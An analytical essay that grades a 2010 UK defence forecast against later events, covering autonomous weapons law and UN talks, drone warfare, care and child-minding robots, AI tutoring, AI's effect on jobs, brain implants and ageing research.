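Under their approach, a robot becomes acceptable mainly by following the law well enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross rejects that standard for decisions to kill people. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that leaving such decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, however good the technology is. She also argued that a commander must remain accountable for an attack because nobody can hold a machine accountable.

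This disagreement matters for DCDC's forecast. If the objection to autonomous weapons is about their performance, better sensors will gradually widen their lawful uses, but if it is one of principle, only a political decision can settle the limits.

The idea that legal compliance would decide how far the technology spreads is proving wrong as a general forecast, although legal review probably does restrain Britain and some of its allies. Russia and Ukraine have added autonomy to their drones because it defeats jamming and reduces drone losses. McAuliffe worries that these incentives will push aside human judgements about proportionate force and the protection of civilians.

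DCDC's forecast that some actors would ignore the rules is *borne out*, though so far the clearest evidence comes from remotely piloted drones. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. Pilots flew those drones by camera and could see whom they were attacking, so the finding concerns human conduct rather than a failure of machine judgement.

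### British policy since 2010

DCDC returned to the subject in March 2011 in a doctrine note, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. It defined an autonomous machine as one able to understand higher-level intent, and classed anything less capable as automated. By that definition no autonomous weapon existed, and even a machine that chose its own targets was only automated if it lacked this understanding. According to the note, the ministry did not intend to develop systems that operated without human intervention in the chain of weapon command. DCDC warned, however, that forces might drift into greater autonomy by small steps, and urged the government to decide quickly what machine behaviour it would accept. It also estimated that true AI was between 5 and 15 years away, a far more confident statement than any about AI in the 2010 report.

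The ministry kept the demanding definition in its 2017 doctrine. In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI found that it differed from the definitions used by most other governments, and argued that this limited Britain's part in international talks. The criticism was fair, because a government that promises never to build autonomous weapons gives up little if almost no weapon meets its definition.

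In June 2022 the ministry adopted five ethical principles for military AI, including responsibility and reliability. It also required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but did not specify how much. In *Proceed with Caution* (December 2023), a second Lords committee found that the government's practice fell short of its aspirations and asked it to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, which the government declined to do. The United States had issued similar principles in 2020 and NATO in 2021, so the "likely" code of ethics is *borne out*, though as several voluntary codes rather than a single code that binds everyone.

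By 2026 the ministry's attention had shifted towards speed. In February, its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) asked industry where rules on testing, manufacture and deployment caused unreasonable cost or delay. The ministry wanted regulation "as permissive and simple as possible", though it also acknowledged that safety was essential. The review covered safety and operating rules and did not propose loosening the law of armed conflict.

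In a call for evidence, the ministry described autonomous systems as able to "sense, decide, and act with some degree of independent decision making". That description covers many machines that DCDC would have called merely automated in 2011. The new wording is much more useful, but it is not the definition of autonomous weapons that the Lords wanted.

### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new rule.

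*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account sympathetic to a treaty, reports that a clear majority at the review conference in Geneva in November 2026 at first backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines.

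The text then grew weaker with each draft. The binding protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on the last night, negotiators were considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still refused, and by half past three the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

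Government experts will now report in 2028 on an instrument that may or may not be binding. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the states that resisted binding rules. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before the conference.

Supporters of the compromise argue that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, and a treaty without them would leave out many of the most important weapons. But it also lets these powers keep delaying. The experts' report will come fourteen years after the first talks, and Ukraine's drone war developed entirely within that time. As DCDC forecast, law has changed more slowly than technology.

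### The "maxim gun" defeat

On page 92, DCDC listed advanced robotics among the capabilities that could inflict a "maxim gun" defeat on a Western force. It presented this as a strategic shock, so it considered the event both unlikely and serious.

The name refers to the Battle of Omdurman in Sudan on 2 September 1898, when an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 25,000 under Herbert Kitchener faced some 50,000 followers of the Sudanese ruler known as the Khalifa. Kitchener's troops had artillery, gunboats, modern rifles and Maxim machine guns, which could fire about 600 rounds a minute. Most of the Khalifa's men charged across open ground and never reached Kitchener's lines. At least 10,000 of them died, compared with fewer than 50 of Kitchener's troops. In DCDC's scenario, a Western army is in the position of the Khalifa's army.

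A defeat on that scale requires a gap in technology that the losing side cannot close during the fighting. Elsewhere in the report, DCDC expected cheap technology to spread widely and people to provide the advantage. Both ideas can be true, but the faster a weapon spreads, the sooner any such gap will close.

In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones gave Azerbaijan an important advantage, but its infantry still had to fight for the ground. Azerbaijan used Turkish armed drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target, to destroy large numbers of Armenian tanks and air-defence systems. It won in 44 days, but the deaths were far less one-sided than at Omdurman. About 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers died, compared with about 3,800 on the Armenian side.

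In Ukraine neither side has kept such a lead for long. McAuliffe recounts that Russia could not at first make enough one-way attack drones, so it turned to Iran for help and then built up its own production. When Russia stepped up its raids with conventional and jet-powered drones in 2026, Ukraine developed interceptor drones. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi examine this contest in *A war of drones* (2026). The expectation that cheap technology would spread has proved correct. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that even individuals and criminal groups can buy or build autonomous weapons.

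Western armies are still at risk, because an army can fall behind in a technology that anyone can buy. In May 2025 about ten Ukrainians played the enemy in Hedgehog, a NATO exercise in Estonia. The Wall Street Journal later reported that in about half a day they notionally destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and struck 30 other targets. The NATO troops moved about without hiding their tents and vehicles, as they might have done before 2022. Exercises exaggerate some things, since nobody has to repair a drone under fire, but this result was lopsided enough to make DCDC's shock believable.

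The Ukrainians at Hedgehog owed their success less to secret equipment than to three years of practice in finding targets and passing the information on quickly. This fits DCDC's view that people would provide the edge, but that forecast is *too vague to grade*, because an analyst can credit almost any victory to the winners' skill. The "maxim gun" shock is also *too vague to grade*. No Western force has suffered such a defeat, but DCDC wrote only that one "could", so even a peaceful 2040 would not prove it wrong.

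## Predictions about civilian robots, work and human enhancement

On page 148, DCDC linked intelligent machines with human enhancement, writing that people unable to cope may become redundant and be replaced by intelligent machines, or be "upgraded". This forecast is *too vague to grade* because DCDC did not specify how many people it meant or how to tell whether someone can cope. Its other forecasts, about care, teaching, work and the human body, are easier to compare with events.

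### Robots for older people

DCDC expected robots to help older people at home and to serve as human-like companions (p. 149). Simple care robots already existed. In *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (2008), the computer scientist Noel Sharkey listed several from Japan, including a feeding arm, a bathtub that washed and rinsed its user, and Paro, a furry robot seal sold as a pet. Sharkey accepted that these robots could help people stay independent, but feared that families and institutions would leave old people alone with them.

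Care robots have spread slowly even in Japan, which has one of the world's oldest populations and has subsidised them for years. In a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 care institutions there, only about 10% had introduced one. The anthropologist James Wright watched staff try out three kinds in a Japanese care home and found that the robots tended to create extra work, because someone had to move, clean and supervise them.

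In one of the largest trials, published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues tested Paro with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some residents had sessions with Paro, some had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest had their usual care. Paro increased residents' pleasure and reduced their agitation compared with usual care. It did only slightly better than the switched-off seal, mainly by keeping people's attention, so much of the benefit apparently came from having something soft to hold.

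Talking companions have spread further. South Korean local authorities have placed more than 10,000 Hyodol dolls in the homes of older people. The dolls, which look like small children, chat with their owners and remind them to take medicine, but they cannot do physical chores such as fetching a glass of water.

Humanoid robots are meant to do the physical work. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything the robot did, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X planned to let owners book remote operators for chores that NEO could not do alone. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, few of them to private homes.

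The forecast is *on course*. Machines can now hold a conversation easily, although this seemed the harder part of companionship in 2010. Lifting a frail person safely out of bed is still difficult for them.

### Child-minding

DCDC also expected robots to mind children, and it cited two works to support its claim that children bond with robots. In one of them, *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center* (2007), Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan describe an experiment in a San Diego nursery. They put QRIO, a 23-inch Sony humanoid, in a classroom of about 12 toddlers for 45 sessions between March and July 2005. The children could come and go as they liked.

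QRIO used its full range of behaviour for the first 27 sessions. Observers who watched recordings without knowing the study's purpose judged that the quality of its interaction with the children rose steadily over this period. The researchers then made the robot predictable for 15 sessions, in some of which it danced to the same song 20 times in a row. The quality of interaction fell sharply, then recovered in the last three sessions, when the researchers restored the full range of behaviour.

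The way the children touched QRIO also changed. Toddlers who touch each other on purpose mostly touch hands and arms. At the start, the pattern of touches on the robot was unrelated to this, but by the end it matched almost perfectly. The children handled a lifeless toy robot roughly, but never QRIO. They ignored a teddy bear that earlier groups had often hugged. When QRIO lay down with a flat battery, some covered it with a blanket and said "night-night".

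This is good evidence that toddlers can stay interested in a robot and treat it rather like another child, but poor evidence that one could mind them, because a teacher was always in the room and a human operator sent the robot a small piece of guidance about every two minutes. Tanaka and colleagues did not test whether a frightened child would go to QRIO for comfort, which would have been closer to what psychologists mean by attachment. According to the University of Tsukuba, the original goal was to explore educational robots.

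DCDC's other source was Sharkey's article, which does report "close bonding and attachment". But Sharkey relied on the San Diego experiment for QRIO, so the two citations are not fully independent. DCDC's reference to the experiment gives the journal's volume as 194 instead of 104, and Sharkey's contains the same mistake, so DCDC may not have consulted the original San Diego paper.

Sharkey used the finding to warn that, because robots keep children physically safe, parents might leave them without human contact for hours or even days, with unknown effects on infants. Sharkey pointed to experiments in which baby monkeys that could attach themselves only to lifeless substitute mothers developed severe social problems. Tanaka and colleagues mentioned the same line of research, but concluded from it that touch matters for affection. DCDC's citation therefore supports the claim that children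 bond with robots, but not the idea that robots can look after them.

Later research has done little to fill the gap. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a review of work with infants and toddlers, found 29 studies, mostly of one child with one robot in a laboratory. Only one followed children over a long period. Research on home robots often collects opinions. In *Child-centered home service design for a family robot companion*, one parent compared the robot's use of a child's name to talking with a real friend, but this comment is not evidence about years of care.

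Some children bonded with Moxie, a talking robot for five- to ten-year-olds that the American company Embodied sold for $799. In December 2024 Embodied ran out of money and warned that the robots would stop working, because they depended on its servers. It sent parents a letter to help them explain this to their children.

The forecast that robots would mind children is *going wrong*. Robots entertain and teach children, but families do not leave infants alone with them, and public opinion is a further obstacle. In a 2012 Eurobarometer survey, 60% of respondents wanted to ban robots from caring for children, older people and the disabled, while 7% wanted to ban them from military use.

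### Tutors that notice confusion

DCDC forecast tutoring systems that would notice a pupil's confusion and adapt to it, and education shaped by genetic and brain screening (pages 142 and 149). Researchers had worked on the first idea since the 1970s. A common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, keeps a running estimate of the probability k that the pupil has mastered a skill. If s is the chance that someone who knows the skill slips up, and g the chance that someone who doesn't know it guesses correctly, then after a wrong answer the estimate becomes:

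new k = ks / [ks + (1 − k)(1 − g)]

Suppose k is 60%, s is 10% and g is 20%. One wrong answer cuts the estimate to about 16%, and the program goes back to an easier problem. A right answer would have raised the estimate to 87%. The method detects that a pupil is lost, but not why. Language models can read the pupil's working and ask about the step that went wrong.

In 2025 Gregory Kestin and colleagues published a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student took one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in class, where instructors used well-tested active teaching methods. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in a median of 49 minutes compared with 60 in class. The researchers had written the tutor's lesson plan and given it correct solutions. The trial also covered only two lessons, so the result shows what a carefully prepared tutor can do with able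 students over a short period.

A British trial tested the technology with younger pupils. Google and the education company Eedi assigned 165 pupils in five secondary schools to different kinds of help with mathematics. In one group, a Google model called LearnLM drafted the tutor's messages and a human tutor checked them. The tutors sent 76% of the drafts with little or no change. Pupils in this group then solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils who had human tutors alone. The gap is small and may be partly due to chance, but even matching a human tutor would be valuable to schools that cannot afford one for every pupil.

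An AI system that simply gives pupils answers can harm their learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the lower exam scores.

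The forecast of adaptive tutoring is *borne out*. Systems that infer confusion from a pupil's face have had less success. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned the use in schools of AI that infers emotions from faces, voices or other bodily signals, except for medical or safety reasons.

Genetic screening has turned out to be a weak guide to teaching. In the largest study of the genetics of education, published in 2022 and based on three million people, a genetic score explained 12% to 16% of the variation in how long people stayed in education. At 14%, a head teacher who knew a child's score would be almost as uncertain as before, because the remaining spread would be √(1 − 0.14), or about 93% of the original. Part of the score's predictive power also reflects family circumstances, and schools can already learn more from a child's past results.

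Brain monitoring has been no more successful. In 2019 a primary school in eastern China put headbands on pupils to measure their concentration, and local officials stopped the scheme after a public outcry. The forecast that genetic and brain screening would shape education is *going wrong*.

### Work

DCDC expected less need for both professional and low-skilled labour (p. 149). Including the professions was perceptive, since many people in 2010 assumed that automation mainly threatened routine work.

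Less labour per task does not always mean fewer jobs. Suppose a law firm spends two hours on each of 50 contracts, and software halves that time. If clients still want 50 contracts, the firm needs 50 hours of work instead of 100. If lower prices lead them to order 120, it needs 120 hours and may hire. In radiology, demand for workers has grown so far. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but by 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

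The strongest evidence of lost jobs concerns young people. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published an analysis of records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that since generative AI spread in late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The analysis accounted for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as higher interest rates. However, technology companies had hired unusually heavily during the pandemic and might have cut junior jobs anyway.

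Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London found a similar pattern in Britain, where firms whose staff did work that AI could help with cut employment by 4.5% relative to other firms, and junior posts by 5.8%.

Other good studies have found very little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time but had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the data ruled out an average effect above 1%. In early 2026 Ivan Yotzov and colleagues reported on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over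 the next three.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because a firm that stops hiring graduates does not change the pay or hours of people already working there. The Danish study could therefore miss the effect that the Stanford one found. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic reported no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed American workers, but tentative signs that young people were finding it harder to get jobs in exposed occupations. All these studies predate the far more capable AI agents of late 2026.

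Machines have spread in low-skilled work but have not yet replaced most workers. Amazon deployed its millionth warehouse robot in 2025 and still employed about 1.5 million people. That October, the New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team hoped to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people by 2033. Amazon said the documents did not represent its overall plans.

The forecast is *on course*, more clearly for junior professional work than for manual jobs. The people affected first are young, educated and at ease with technology but inexperienced, which does not match DCDC's picture of workers unable to cope. For those who have jobs, software can partly make up for inexperience without any change to their bodies. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant,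 agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most.

### Brain implants

On pages 141 to 142, DCDC discussed changes in the body and mind, including implants that aid memory. The 2007 edition of the UK MOD's *Strategic Trends*, which looked ahead 30 years, had already raised the possibility of an information chip wired directly to the brain by 2035, The Guardian reported at the time.

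Judging such forecasts requires distinguishing devices that restore a lost function from those that take a person beyond the normal range. DCDC made a related distinction in a 2021 paper on human augmentation, written with the German armed forces. According to Drone Wars' *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation to fully exploit drones* (2021), the paper defined "optimisation" as improving performance up to the limit of human biology and "enhancement" as going beyond it. It called for the armed forces to treat a person as a "platform", like a vehicle or ship, and to explore brain interfaces, drugs and gene therapy. The Independent reported that the 2018 edition of *Global Strategic Trends* had discussed similar technologies, including gene editing and "cognitive prosthesis".

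Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals to it, have made good progress in restoring lost functions. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man with motor neurone disease whose speech others could barely understand. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. As he tried to talk, software converted the signals into speech sounds and then into the most probable words, which a computer read out in a copy of his former voice. The system got 97.5% of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. He spoke at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

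Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had fitted its device in 21 people by January 2026, most of them paralysed. Engineers compare such systems by how much information a user can convey by selecting targets on a screen:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − wrong) / seconds

N is the number of possible targets. A user who makes 60 correct selections and 3 wrong ones in a minute, from a grid of 36, conveys about 4.9 bits a second. Neuralink's first user reached 8.0, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. That rate is transformative for a paralysed person, but an able-bodied person would undergo brain surgery and end up slightly slower than with a mouse.

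Memory implants are at an earlier stage. Youssef Ezzyat, Michael Kahana and colleagues worked with 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. A program learned which patterns of brain activity came before a patient forgot a word, and stimulated the brain whenever it detected one. Patients recalled about 15% more words. In 2018, a second American team reported a gain of about 35% after trying to reproduce the brain activity that occurred when each patient remembered successfully. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have compensated for that damage, and researchers have not shown that an implant can improve a healthy memory.

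The forecast of implants that aid memory is *on course* for patients. It is much less likely to come true for healthy soldiers, because the risk of infection or bleeding is hard to justify for a modest benefit.

### Lenses, drugs and monitoring

DCDC also described a contact lens used as a display. In June 2022 Drew Perkins, the head of the American company Mojo Vision, wore a prototype with a screen less than half a millimetre across. Seven months later the company stopped work on the lens for lack of money and laid off most of its staff. Others are still trying to develop one, but glasses serve much of the same purpose and are easier to power. Meta began selling a pair with a built-in display for $799 in September 2025. The lens is only just *on course*, because it has worked on an eye but may never find enough buyers.

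Drugs meant to sharpen thinking have disappointed. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined 47 trials of stimulants in healthy people. Modafinil, a treatment for excessive sleepiness, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person to about the 55th percentile. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) would lift the same person to about the 58th. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues found that 40 people given such drugs worked harder but made worse choices when solving puzzles about which items to pack into a limited space.

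These drugs are more useful to tired people, and the US Air Force has allowed pilots to take modafinil on some long missions. This use is optimisation in the 2021 paper's terms. This part of the forecast is *too vague to grade*, because a slight improvement and a dramatic one would both count as sharper thinking.

DCDC's forecast that drugs might help people detect intent is *going wrong*. It probably drew partly on research into oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding. In 2007 Gregor Domes and colleagues found that 30 men were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes after sniffing oxytocin. Sina Radke and Ellen de Bruijn repeated the experiment in 2015 and found no overall improvement.

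Remote monitoring of soldiers' moods is already partly possible. The US Space Force has tested watches that track its members' exercise and heart rate as an alternative to yearly fitness tests, and similar sensors can warn of exhaustion or heatstroke. Moods are harder to measure, because a racing heart may mean fear, excitement or exercise. Facial expressions are not much more reliable. A 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons. The forecast is *on course* for stress and fatigue, but a commander who used today's devices to judge morale would often be misled.

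### The "cure for ageing"

On page 92, DCDC listed a "cure for ageing" among its strategic shocks, so it thought the event unlikely. The entry was probably inspired in part by a July 2009 study in which the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of elderly mice by 9% in males and 14% in females.

A cure would be far more radical than a treatment for any one disease. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years:

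risk at age x = risk at age 30 × 2^((x − 30)/8)

The risk of dying at 70 is about 32 times the risk at 30. If the risk stayed at a 30-year-old's level for ever, say 1 in 1,500 a year, people would live another 1,500 years on average. If ageing only slowed, the risk would take longer to double, but the gain in lifespan would be much smaller.

Nothing like this has happened. Life expectancy at birth in Britain rose by less than a year between 2008–10 and 2021–23, partly because the pandemic held it down. A trial published in 2025 gave 114 people low doses of rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks and found no significant effect on its main measure, fat around the internal organs. In January 2026 American regulators allowed Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of partial reprogramming, a technique that tries to return old cells to a younger state. The company will test it on diseases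 that damage the optic nerve, with the aim of restoring sight rather than extending life.

The shock is *too vague to grade* because, as with the "maxim gun" defeat, its absence in 2040 would not prove DCDC wrong.
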